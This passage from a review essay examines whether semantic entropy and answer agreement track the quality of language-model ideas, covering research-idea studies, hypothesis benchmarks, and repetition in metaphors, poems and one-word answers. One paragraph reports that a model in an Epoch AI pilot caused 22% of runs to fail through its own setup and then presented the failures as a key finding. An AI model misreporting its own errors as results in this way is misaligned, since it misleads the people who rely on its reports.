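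MacGyver's impossible problems could also be used to check the method, because they have one right answer, which is that the goal cannot be reached. Suppose entropy predicted errors strongly on those problems but hardly at all on the solvable ones, with the same judge and a similar spread of scores. The weak correlation on the solvable problems would then be good evidence for exploration. Without this comparison, a weak correlation may only mean that the method could not have detected a strong one. More candidates per step would help by raising the maximum possible entropy, and expert verdicts on even a small part of HypoGen would show how far to trust the panel there.

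Sen and colleagues also make the more modest claim that breadth and quality can vary separately, which is better supported by experiments that change one and observe the other. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) describes a method that makes a model's answers more varied by combining the model with its base model. An automatic quality score fell only from 5.93 to 5.85, and people judged the method's answers the most creative for 79.6% of the prompts in one set and 61.8% in another. Tian and colleagues found that a wider search can also improve solutions. When they told GPT-4 to list what each object could do before solving a MacGyver problem, the share of infeasible solutions fell by 4.3 percentage points and the share of efficient ones rose by 6.5.

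These results do not depend on semantic entropy being free of error. *CreativeInstruct* (2026), a later method for training more creative models, uses it as one of several measures of diversity and scores coherence, fluency and relevance separately. This is safe as long as nobody treats high entropy alone as a sign of good ideas.

### Methods that reduce hallucination

If variety and error came from the same source, methods that suppress errors should also suppress variety. In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Mohor, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) tested three such methods, expecting this result. All six researchers also worked on the semantic entropy study.

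Chain of Verification (CoVe) makes a model draft an answer, write questions that check the draft, answer them and revise. Decoding by Contrasting Layers (DoLa) picks each token by subtracting an earlier layer's predictions from the final layer's, which favours tokens whose probability rises in the later layers. Retrieval adds relevant documents to the prompt, in this case the three best matches from a collection of programming tutorials, documentation and code.

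The researchers applied the methods to five Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and averaged the results of three runs. One benchmark, NeoCoder, has 199 programming problems with up to five added constraints that ban particular techniques. The other, CS4, consists of story-writing tasks with 7 to 39 constraints, and the researchers used only three of the models on it. The table shows changes in divergent creativity relative to the same model without the method.

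| Method | NeoCoder | CS4 |
|---|---|---|
| CoVe | Up to +12.5% for Llama 1B, +2% to +4% for Llama 8B and Qwen-Coder 7B, −3% to +2% for Mistral 7B | +5% to +8% for the Llama models, about +2% for Mistral 7B |
| DoLa | Mostly −2.5% to −0.5% | About −8% for Llama 1B, −3% to −2% for the others |
| Retrieval | −5% to +3% | No test, for lack of a suitable collection |

Convergent creativity hardly changed with any method. Mohor and colleagues conclude that CoVe raises divergent creativity, DoLa lowers it and retrieval has no real effect. The CoVe result is the most convincing because it appears on both benchmarks and is sometimes large. On NeoCoder, the evidence against DoLa is the consistency of its small losses, because their size doesn't distinguish it from retrieval, which produced a larger drop for Llama 8B. Mohor and colleagues suspect that retrieval did little because tutorials are a poor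 match for programming problems told as stories, so a better collection might have a different effect.

NeoCoder's divergent score is the share of techniques in a solution that do not appear in about 30 human solutions to the same problem, so none of these figures is a semantic entropy. If a program uses five techniques and one of them is absent from the human solutions, it scores 0.2, and a 12.5% increase would raise this to 0.225. A model that wrote this program every time would still score 0.2, but its semantic entropy would be zero. If it instead alternated equally between three methods that all appear in the human solutions, its semantic entropy would be ln 3 and its NeoCoder score would be zero.

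The CS4 score multiplies the shares of two-, three- and four-word sequences that are not repeats. It rewards varied wording, so a model could score well by telling the same plot in different words. Semantic clustering would ignore those differences in wording.

The NeoCoder score also counts unusual techniques in programs that fail their tests, so, like the novelty judge in the later study, it can reward mistakes. The experiment did not measure how many errors each method removed. The share of NeoCoder programs that passed their tests and obeyed the constraints stayed about the same, so divergent creativity changed without a clear gain in correctness. The results can help someone choose between CoVe and DoLa for brainstorming, but they do not show whether a model that makes fewer errors also produces fewer ideas.

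## Research ideas and hypotheses judged by experts and later findings

In the MacGyver and HypoGen experiments, a language model judged the quality of the answers. For research ideas, experts can instead rate a proposal, a researcher can carry it out, and papers published after the model's training can support or contradict a hypothesis. Researchers could use this evidence to test whether good ideas come from widely dispersed samples. They could also test whether an idea's quality is predicted by agreement, the share of samples in the same semantic cluster as that idea.

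As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of whether semantic entropy or cluster size is related to the quality of open-ended hypotheses. Researchers have answered parts of the question by counting how many different ideas a model produces, having experts rate some of them, and taking majority votes on hypotheses that have one right label.

### Four thousand ideas, about 200 of them distinct

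Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared a model's research ideas with those of experts on seven topics in language processing, such as reducing bias or improving factual accuracy through better prompts. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 short ideas for each topic because they expected only a small fraction to be good. Each prompt contained six example ideas, ten relevant papers picked at random from a larger set, and the titles of all earlier ideas, with a request to avoid repeating them.

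To find repeats, they converted each idea to a vector with a sentence encoder and calculated its cosine similarity to every earlier idea on the topic. They counted an idea as a duplicate if any similarity was above 0.8, a threshold they chose by reading pairs of ideas. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas, or 5%, were not duplicates, and the running total of these levelled off as the run continued. In *HypoSpace*, Chen and colleagues found that the cumulative entropy of proposals also levelled off early for models that do not reason before answering.

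Semantic entropy can vary widely for the same number of distinct ideas. If the 4,000 ideas were spread evenly over 200 clusters, the entropy would be ln 200, or 5.30 nats. If 3,801 of them were versions of one idea and the other 199 appeared once each, it would be 0.46 nats, or 1.6 effective answers.

The duplicate test probably undercounts distinct ideas. It compares each idea with all earlier ones, including those already marked as duplicates, so a series of small variations can end far from the original idea and still be counted entirely as duplicates. Sentence encoders can also miss a decisive difference between two similar texts, as Hoche and colleagues found with contradictory answers. But even if the true number of distinct ideas were ten times higher, half of the ideas would still be repeats, although every prompt asked for new ones.

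Using more models adds little variety, as Hou and Tang's results on logic puzzles suggested. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) compared sets of ten hypotheses using the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of answers without clustering them. The score is computed from a table of the cosine similarities between all ten hypotheses. After every entry is divided by ten, the table's eigenvalues add up to 1, and the score is e raised to their entropy.

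| Source of the ten hypotheses | Papers on AI for materials science | Papers from *PLOS Biology* |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one paper | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Ten models, one paper | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Ten different papers | 6.5 | 7.4 |

Ten hypotheses with no similarity would score 10. In the materials science set, two models' hypotheses about the same paper have an average similarity of 0.64. If every pair had this similarity, one eigenvalue would be 0.676 and the other nine would be 0.036, giving a score of 3.8. Even hypotheses about unrelated papers have some similarity, so a realistic maximum is nearer 7 than 10. The scores are also not comparable with effective numbers based on clusters. But changing the model adds much less variety than changing the paper, so ten models that propose the same idea provide much less evidence than ten independent scientists would.

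### Expert ratings before and after the work

Si and colleagues asked 49 experts to write one idea each, and had a model rewrite all the human and AI ideas in the same style. Then 79 researchers scored the ideas from 1 to 10 without knowing their source. The AI ideas were those that ranked highest in an automatic ranking, and Si also picked another set from the same pool by hand.

Reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the experts' ideas 4.84. Overall scores were 4.85 and 4.68, a difference that could be due to chance. The hand-picked AI ideas scored higher, at 5.81 for novelty and 5.34 overall. The experts ranked their submitted ideas, on average, only in the top 43% of their past ideas, so the AI ideas were compared with the experts' ordinary work rather than their best.

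A very repetitive pool can contain ideas that experts rate highly. The reviewers saw only the selected ideas, so they could not have penalised the repetition.

Such ratings are also noisy. Si and colleagues split the reviewers in half and checked how often one half's picks for the best and worst quarters of the ideas matched the other half's scores. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and a similar test on papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021 gave 66.0%. As on MacGyver, this noise would weaken any measured correlation with quality.

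In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from the earlier study to carry out. The model had produced 24 of the ideas and experts the other 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and each wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the choice of dataset but not the proposed method. Blind reviewers then scored the finished projects in 181 new reviews.

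| Score (1–10) | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also finished lower on all four, but with only 43 projects these final differences could be due to chance. An idea's scores before and after the project were mostly only weakly correlated, and for excitement about the AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative. Even if large clusters contained the ideas that reviewers like best, these results give little reason to expect those ideas to work better.

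Newer models are also better at proposing research than at planning it. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. The models suggested promising research directions but struggled to design experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then treated these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models in a later round, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

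### Why variety matters for the best idea

Variety can improve the best idea in a pool even if it leaves the average unchanged. Suppose the quality of different ideas follows a bell curve. The best of 200 will then be about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 4,000 about 3.6. If the model in Si and colleagues' study had produced 4,000 different ideas of the same average quality, the best would have been almost one standard deviation better. A user benefits only if a ranking method can find the best idea, which is harder in a longer list.

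Studies of product ideas suggest that higher average quality can outweigh a lack of variety. In *Large Language Models for Idea Generation in Innovation*, Meincke, Girotra and colleagues (2024) collected 400 ideas for products that college students might buy for less than $50, half from students and half from GPT-4. In a survey, the average estimated chance of purchase was about 40% for the students' ideas and 47% for GPT-4's, or 49% when the prompt included examples of good ideas. GPT-4 produced 35 of the best 40 ideas. On the same kind of task, Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024) found in *Prompting Diverse Ideas* that GPT-4's ideas were less varied than those of a group of people, although a prompt that made the model work in steps produced ideas nearly as varied as the group's.

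GPT-4's ideas were therefore less varied than the students', but buyers rated them higher. This comparison does not show which of GPT-4's ideas were good, or whether buyers liked the ones it repeated most often.

Training can also improve the quality of hypotheses while reducing their variety. When O'Neill and colleagues trained models on HypoGen, a judge preferred the trained models' hypotheses in 86% to 92% of comparisons, but an index of how distinct the ideas were fell from 0.715 to 0.629 for one model. *Mechanist* (2026), a system that proposes hypotheses about how AI models work, scores quality and breadth separately because a set of strong hypotheses can all come from a small area of science. Giving the system a graph of scientific knowledge widened the range of its hypotheses, and their variety levelled off sooner without it.

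### "Uncertainty" as a lack of shared wording

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Biomedical Hypothesis Generators*, report that increasing uncertainty helps models propose hypotheses. They extracted pairs of background knowledge and hypotheses from medical papers, and tested models on 200 pairs from papers published in August 2023. They chose models trained on text from before March 2023, so the models could not have seen those papers. GPT-4 scored the proposals from 0 to 3 for novelty, relevance, significance and verifiability (whether existing methods or data could test them). Three biomedical experts scored a sample of them in the same way.

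Qi and colleagues measured uncertainty with SelfBLEU, which compares the short word sequences in each hypothesis with those in the others. Little overlap means high uncertainty. They considered methods based on entropy and meaning, including Kuhn and colleagues' method, but found that repeated sampling took too many resources. Like the CS4 score for stories, SelfBLEU measures variety in wording, not meaning. Qi and colleagues also calculated it over all the hypotheses a model generated, so it does not isolate the spread of answers to a single prompt.

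Prompts with examples tended to produce lower uncertainty, less novelty and better verifiability than prompts without them. In the experts' ratings of GPT-3.5 Turbo, five examples similar to the question lowered novelty from 1.54 to 1.31 and raised verifiability from 2.08 to 2.62. For Llama 2 70B, however, five randomly chosen examples raised novelty from 1.77 to 2.15 and verifiability from 1.92 to 2.31. SelfBLEU may therefore help to show whether a prompt favours novel or testable hypotheses, but it does not measure their overall merit.

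Qi and colleagues then divided the work among several agents, which are copies of a model with different instructions. An analyst extracted keywords, an engineer searched the medical database PubMed, a scientist wrote a hypothesis, and a critic could send it back for revision. This improved the hypotheses. The search tool barely helped a single model but gave the group some further improvement. Qi and colleagues attribute the group's success to greater uncertainty, but the critic could also have improved the hypotheses by catching mistakes. An experiment that increased uncertainty without adding criticism would distinguish these explanations.

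### Majority vote and grounding in the literature

*Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation* (Xiong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest test of agreement. In its benchmark, TruthHypo, a model predicts how two biological entities are related, for example whether a chemical raises the activity of a gene, lowers it or has no relation to it. The correct answers come from PubTator 3.0, a graph of relations extracted from medical papers. Models could use relations from papers published before 2023. The test used relations from 2024 onwards that more than one paper had reported, excluding any pair of entities that the earlier papers had already linked.

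Of the 2,024 test questions, 674 have "no relation" as the right answer. This label is less certain than the others because it means only that the graph contains no direct link between the two entities, and later research could still find one.

Xiong and colleagues also built KnowHD, which checks how well existing knowledge supports a hypothesis. It splits the hypothesis and the model's reasoning into individual claims, finds relevant papers or graph relations for each, and uses a language model to judge whether they fully support it. The grounding score is the share of claims that are fully supported. GPT-4o mini answered 61% of the chemical and gene questions correctly when given both the graph and the literature. Of its answers with grounding scores above 0.8, 73% were correct.

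When GPT-4o mini used only its own knowledge, taking the single answer built from the likeliest tokens gave an accuracy of 58.79%. Sampling five answers and choosing the most common raised this to 61.86%, and choosing the one with the highest grounding score gave 59.83%. The majority vote therefore got about 41 more of the 2,024 questions right than the grounding score did. When the model could also consult the graph, the literature or both, choosing by grounding score was more accurate than the majority vote, reaching 63.44% with both.

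The majority vote beat the single answer by about three points, so agreement is some evidence of correctness here. But every question has one right label out of three, so this confirms what semantic entropy had already shown on trivia. The model does not choose which chemical or gene to study, and most of the variety in real hypotheses comes from that choice.

Xiong and colleagues also tested an open-ended task, using the dataset of Qi and colleagues. GPT-4o mini wrote five hypotheses for each background, and two experts compared the best grounded with the worst grounded in 54 pairs. They judged the better grounded hypothesis more likely to be true 59.3% of the time. The published p-value of 0.027 matches a one-sided test with 108 independent judgments, twice the number of pairs. Counting each pair once gives a p-value of about 0.1, so this is weak evidence for grounding. There was no majority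 vote to compare grounding with, because the prompt asked for five different hypotheses.

Grounding also has a bias against new claims. The literature cannot fully support a claim that nobody has published, so KnowHD may give a low score to the part of a hypothesis that makes it new.

### Ranking ideas without counting repeats

Systems that propose research ideas usually discard repeated ideas. Si and colleagues removed duplicates before ranking, so an idea the model had written 300 times counted the same as one it had written once. They then ran a five-round tournament in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared two ideas at a time. An idea gained a point for each win and faced opponents with similar totals.

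Google's AI co-scientist, described in *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025), has a similar design. One component calculates how similar the hypotheses are, so the system can group them and remove near-copies. Another runs a tournament with Elo ratings, the points system used in chess. A model compares two hypotheses, sometimes through a simulated debate between scientists, and points move from the loser to the winner. The tournament is more likely to pair similar hypotheses, so the similarity measure affects which hypotheses are compared, but a hypothesis gains no points for resembling many others.

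A tournament's rankings depend on the accuracy of its judge. When Si and colleagues tested their judge on 1,200 conference papers, the ten papers it ranked highest had an average review score of 6.42, and the ten it ranked lowest averaged 4.69. On the research proposals, the same judge matched the experts on which ideas were good or bad only 53.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. Gottweis and colleagues checked their ratings on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and found that answers with higher ratings were more often correct. Each GPQA question has one right answer, so this check has the same limitation as the majority vote in TruthHypo.

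*Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect* (2026) goes further and counts agreement as a fault. It measures this with a collapse rate, which is the size of the largest cluster divided by the number of hypotheses in a run. In the antibiotic example from the first section, four of the ten replies proposed an efflux pump, so the collapse rate is 0.4. A majority vote over the same ten replies would choose the pump as the best answer.

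### What a large cluster could mean

Agreement among samples can be evidence for a hypothesis because a well-supported hypothesis can be reached in many ways. One sample may start from the drug's chemistry, another from the strain's genes and a third from similar outbreaks, and all three may arrive at the efflux pump. Errors are often arbitrary, so they should scatter over many small clusters. The success of majority voting on TruthHypo fits this account. A doctor who must treat a patient today also has good reason to check the most common explanation first.

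On the other hand, an idea may be frequent because many papers mention it. The samples all come from one model, so they share its biases and gaps in knowledge, and the low Vendi scores for ten models suggest that other models share many of these. A research group's competitors will also get the most common idea if they use the same model. That idea may be correct but not worth proposing because someone has already tested it.

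The case for majority voting is also weaker when there are several good answers. With one right answer, voting works if the model gives that answer more often than any particular wrong one. Suppose a model gives each of 14 good ideas 5% of the time and each of three bad ideas 10% of the time. A random sample is good 70% of the time, but a majority vote over many samples almost always picks a bad idea, because the votes for good ideas are split 14 ways. Finer clustering makes this worse when it splits a good idea into variants.

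Small clusters are no more reliable as a guide. A rare idea may be one that most researchers would overlook, or a mistake like the impossible uses of tools in the MacGyver problems. Comparing the ideas with published research can help to identify the obvious ones. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the overall distribution of ideas that models generate with that of ideas in papers written by people. If a large cluster of the model's samples contains an idea that is also common in the literature, the idea is probably obvious. An idea that is rare in the literature would be more interesting, though it could also be an error that the model makes consistently.

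A direct test would sample many ideas from one prompt, record the size of each cluster, and have experts rate one idea per cluster without knowing its size. About 85 ideas would give the usual 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between cluster size and rating. Si and colleagues sent reviewers 81 different ideas across their two AI groups, so a test of this size is practical. Those ideas had all been selected for quality, so using them would underestimate the correlation, and a new test should draw from the whole pool. Carrying out the ideas would be more informative than rating them, but at the rates Si and colleagues paid, each project would cost about $2,700 in wages.

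## Metaphors and poems that models repeat

A research idea may recur across many samples because it is right, but this can't explain why a metaphor about time recurs, since no metaphor is the right one. A model that keeps comparing time to a river still gets the same low semantic entropy as one that keeps naming Paris as the capital of France.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected the best-known evidence of this repetition. They started with 37,426 short prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots, and used GPT-4o to pick out those with more than one valid answer. This left 26,070 open-ended prompts, which they named Infinity-Chat. More than half ask for creative writing, and 15% ask for ideas. The experiments used 100 of these prompts and more than 70 models, and the paper covers 25 of the models in detail.

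### Similarity within and between models

Each model answered each prompt 50 times at temperature 1. Jiang and colleagues converted the answers to vectors with a sentence encoder and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of answers a model gave to the same prompt. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers to different prompts had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2.

The average similarity between responses from different models was 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Some models also shared exact wording. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models wrote the same nine words. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by competing companies, used several of the same phrases to describe a range of iPhone cases.

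The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. The 25 models wrote 50 answers each, and Jiang and colleagues plotted the vectors for all 1,250 answers in two dimensions. They originally wrote that the answers formed "just two primary clusters", a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". In the current version of the paper, they more cautiously describe two visually prominent regions in the plot.

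### One common metaphor and many rare ones

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute this example on five grounds. They asked 15 mostly newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for metaphors about time and 11 other topics, and collected 50 answers from each model on each topic.

Three of their arguments concern the geometry of the vectors. The same kind of plot showed more than two groups for every topic, and about six for the topic of time. The plot's two dimensions also capture only 25% to 41% of the variation between answers. When the researchers ran three clustering algorithms on vectors with many more dimensions, they found between 4 and 52 clusters per topic.

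The fourth argument uses no vectors. Claude Fable 5, a language model from Anthropic, read each answer about time and recorded what time was compared to. It did the same for 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models. The table shows the percentage of answers that contain each comparison. In the first and last columns, an answer with several comparisons counts once for each of them.

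| Time compared to | Newer models, all 750 answers | Newer models, 617 answers with one metaphor | Original study, 2,150 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5 | 85.1 | 90.2 |
| A sculptor | 18.4 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| A weaver or tapestry | 13.6 | 3.9 | 3.3 |

The fifth argument is that time is an unusually favourable topic for the claim. Of the 12 topics, time had the most similar answers within each model. When Claude Fable 5 sorted a sample of answers by their main idea, the most common idea accounted for 68% of the answers about time but only 23% of those about nature.

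The labels are the strongest of this evidence, because a comparison that appears in 3.3% of answers can hardly be one of two main clusters. The clustering results are less convincing because they depend on the settings and the number of answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues cut the original data down to the size of their own set, two of the three algorithms found three clusters or fewer. The 43 models are also a different group from the 25 in the original plot.

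Correcting the description does not make the models look more varied. Two equally common metaphors would give an effective number of 2, while the 617 answers that use only one metaphor give 1.86, or 0.62 nats. The effective number for all 750 answers is 6.23, but much of that comes from five models that often offered several metaphors to choose from. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the river metaphor dominates, but they argue that a different prompt may be enough to make the others more common, since they already appear in answers to an ordinary prompt.

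### What a similarity of 0.8 means

A similarity score needs a null model, a baseline for how similar the answers would be if the models were not converging on the same ideas. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues gave only the similarity between answers to different prompts, which might be a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph about doubling the oxygen in the air. Any two sensible answers to the same prompt will be more alike than that, because they share a topic, vocabulary and usually a format. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the figure as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline.

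Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the original study's answers by idea in two ways. They built a stricter baseline from pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and one about a thief stealing hours.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | About 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas according to Claude Fable 5 | 0.70 | 20% |
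| Same prompt, different ideas according to clustering | 0.72 | 32% |

A similarity above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers contain the same idea. Cosine similarity ranked a pair that Claude Fable 5 labeled as having the same idea above a pair it labeled as having different ideas only about 73% of the time.

A shared writing style may raise the similarity scores further. Chatbots tend to use similar lengths, tones and stock phrases, so their answers can have similar vectors even when the ideas differ. Nobody has measured how large this effect is among answers to the same prompt. Among answers to different prompts it is negligible, since the median similarity was 0.111 for two answers from the same model and 0.109 for two from different models. Separating style from ideas within a prompt would require human answers to the same prompts.

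Semantic entropy does not have this weakness. If a model compared time to ten different things in ten samples, always in the same style, the average cosine similarity might be about 0.7. Two-way entailment would still put each metaphor in its own cluster, so semantic entropy would reach its maximum of 2.30 nats.

Jiang and colleagues also found that the 50 most similar answers to each prompt came from about eight models on average. They would all come from one model if every model had its own distinct answers, and from about 22, like a random 50, if similarity between answers were unrelated to which model wrote them. Without the result for 25 truly different writers, it is hard to say whether eight is high.

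Some of the original findings still hold. Answers from the same newer model had an average similarity of 0.805, in line with the original result. Similarities above 0.8 are also two to three times as common in the original data as among pairs with different ideas. This ratio uses a figure of 61.2% that Jiang and colleagues obtained with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety. Most answers also compare time to a river. It is still unknown how much of the similarity between answers comes from shared ideas.

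Jiang and colleagues found that min-p left most of the similarity in place, and originally concluded that developers needed to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that no one has shown that min-p increases variety, so its failure is little evidence about other methods. They tried five new wordings of the prompt, one of which told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five increased the spread of the vectors. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that Claude Fable 5 could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance, and the share of unclassifiable answers roughly doubled.

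### Counting distinct answers

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on human judgements of whether two answers differ, so they did not have to set a similarity threshold. They treat two answers as different if someone who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. A story with the same plot and new character names does not count as different. The classifier matched human judgements on 79 of 100 test pairs.

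Under this rule, a user's needs determine how finely to cluster the answers, but users may disagree. One researcher interviewed for *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) described the opposite case, in which a model wrote stories with many different plots, all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. The researcher was unsure whether to call the stories similar.

Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 1,100 prompts, including requests for riddles, horse names and car recommendations. They also scored utility from 1 to 10, giving credit for quality but none for repeated answers. The models date from 2024, and newer ones have replaced them.

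| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Ten answers in three clusters have a semantic entropy between 0.64 and 1.09 nats, depending on how evenly they are divided. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 distinct meanings on open-ended prompts, slightly below the 1.89 that Kuhn and colleagues found for trivia questions a model answered correctly. The clustering rules differ, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but by this measure Claude 3.5 Sonnet's uncertainty on open-ended prompts appeared about as low as a model's uncertainty on trivia questions it answers correctly.

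A model can give many distinct answers that are of little use. Llama 3.2 1B gave the most distinct answers of the 20 models tested, but its utility was lower than GPT-4o's. Within both the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families, the smallest model gave the most distinct answers and the larger ones generally gave fewer.

The researchers then tried to get more variety from three of the large models. Paraphrasing the prompt or telling the model to give each user a novel answer helped only slightly. Asking for a different answer while keeping the earlier ones in the conversation produced about as many distinct answers as eight people gave to the same prompts. The models could therefore produce many answers that seldom appeared when each request was separate.

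### A million poems

Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, looked for rare answers on a much larger scale. They paired 15 poetic forms with 248 topics to get 3,720 combinations, such as a haiku about incarceration. For each combination, 19 models wrote one prompt each, and 16 models with publicly available weights then wrote a poem for every prompt, producing 1,130,888 poems.

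Some of the words and phrases that models repeated in their poems were common to all models, and others were specific to one family. Every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of theirs, while no other model used it in more than 2%. Ministral 3 models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush".

The models also repeated rhymes, but they used a wide range of them. Even when Matthews and Hamilton counted only rhymes between lines at most two apart, each model rhymed between 3,794 and 6,929 different words, with larger models rhyming more. The most common 1% of rhyming pairs accounted for 31% to 50% of all rhymes, depending on the model.

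Matthews and Hamilton call this laziness rather than inability, and conclude that models can write novel poems but seldom do. Their data support this better for vocabulary than for whole poems, because a poem with a rare rhyme may still express a stock idea, and the study did not judge the poems' quality. Some of the rare words are mistakes, such as "unrelentless", which Qwen models used in 20 poems.

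Each model answered each prompt only once, so the experiment does not measure dispersion in the sense that semantic entropy does. The thousands of rhymes come from prompts about thousands of combinations of form and topic, so they show how wide a model's vocabulary is across many requests, but not how likely the rarer words are when someone repeats one request. Knowing this range is still useful because a user can change the request.

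### What ten samples leave out

Suppose that one model gave metaphors about time with the frequencies in the middle column of the first table, so that 85.1% of its answers mentioned a river. The chance that ten samples would all do so is

0.851¹⁰ = 0.20.

One user in five would measure a semantic entropy of zero, even though the 617 answers behind these frequencies contain 11 different metaphors. The Good-Turing formula would not reveal the problem, because it estimates that no other meanings remain when none has been seen exactly once. A user would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing a metaphor that has a probability of 1%.

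Low entropy on a creative prompt is poor evidence that a model cannot give other answers. Zhang and colleagues got many more distinct answers from the same models by showing them their earlier answers. Similarly, in Hou and Tang's logic puzzles, models usually found a solution they seldom gave when added facts ruled out the one they gave most often.

Low entropy is often evidence of knowledge on a trivia question, but not on a request for a metaphor, where there is no fact to know. A model may repeat the river metaphor because people often compare time to a river, or because of the training that companies give it after it has learned from text. A detector built for trivia would still report high confidence.

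The score predicts what will happen if the user repeats the request. If ten samples all mention a river, the next ten probably will too. A user who wants something else is more likely to get it by changing the prompt or adding the earlier answers to it than by sampling again.

### Agreement between different models

Another way to look for variety is to ask a different model. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps in 13 languages. They sampled 50 answers to each of 390 prompts from each of 23 models with publicly available weights. About three people had also answered each prompt. The average cosine similarity between two answers was 0.857 when they came from the same model, 0.750 when they came from different models and 0.657 when they came from different people.

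Switching models therefore adds more variety than resampling one, though less than asking another person. Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in every language except Basque. One model's repeated answers were more alike than different people's answers in all 13 languages. This second gap also appeared with two other sentence encoders and with a measure based only on shared character sequences. It was larger when a model translated well into the language.

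The exceptions among individual models show that high dispersion can come from incoherent text. The smallest Gemma 3 models seemed varied in Japanese and Basque, but when Davey and colleagues read the answers, they found incoherent text. Such text would also raise semantic entropy.

The objection about shared ideas applies here too. Answers from different models had a similarity of 0.750, only slightly above the 0.70 to 0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for different ideas, using the same encoder on other prompts. The models' answers were also about four times as long as the human ones. Cutting all answers to 500 characters hardly changed the gap for repeated answers from one model, but the researchers did not check this for answers from different models.

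Models can differ from one another without offering many different ideas, as their metaphors about time show. Schaeffer and colleagues split the total variation of the pooled vectors into a part within models and a part between them. For time, the total was 0.301 and the part within models was 0.144, so slightly more than half came from differences between models. Yet four fifths of the answers mentioned a river. Much of the difference between models is probably in wording, length and format, such as whether a model offers one metaphor or several.

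*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked models for single words, which removed style almost entirely. It gave 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only," to 105 models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and repeated each prompt eight times per model. It counts exact matches, so it needs no sentence encoder. "Oak" made up 95% of all the answers about trees, and "hammer" 95% of those about tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, one word made up at least 80% of the answers. When asked simply to pick a word, models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

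Word frequency in English does not alone explain the favourites. The top answer had an average share of 63%, but would have had 12% if models chose among the words they gave in proportion to how often people use them. The one-word format did not create the pattern either, since 95% of the answers about trees still began with oak when Parikh dropped the length instruction.

Models that didn't give the most common answer often agreed on another one. Of the condiment answers other than "ketchup", 91% were "mustard". A few models consistently gave less common answers. Claude Fable 5 named mango as a fruit and gouda as a cheese in all eight runs, so its semantic entropy for these prompts was zero, although most other models answered differently. Only its first answer to each prompt would add variety to a set of answers from other models.

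Agreement is evidence for an answer only if the models would have been less likely to agree on a worse one. If a second model says "oak" 95% of the time whatever the merits of oaks, its agreement tells the user almost nothing about which tree to choose. A standard formula shows how quickly shared habits reduce the value of extra votes. If n models give votes with the same average correlation ρ between any two of them, they are worth

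n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With a correlation of 0.5, ten models are worth 1.8 independent votes, and even a hundred are worth less than two.

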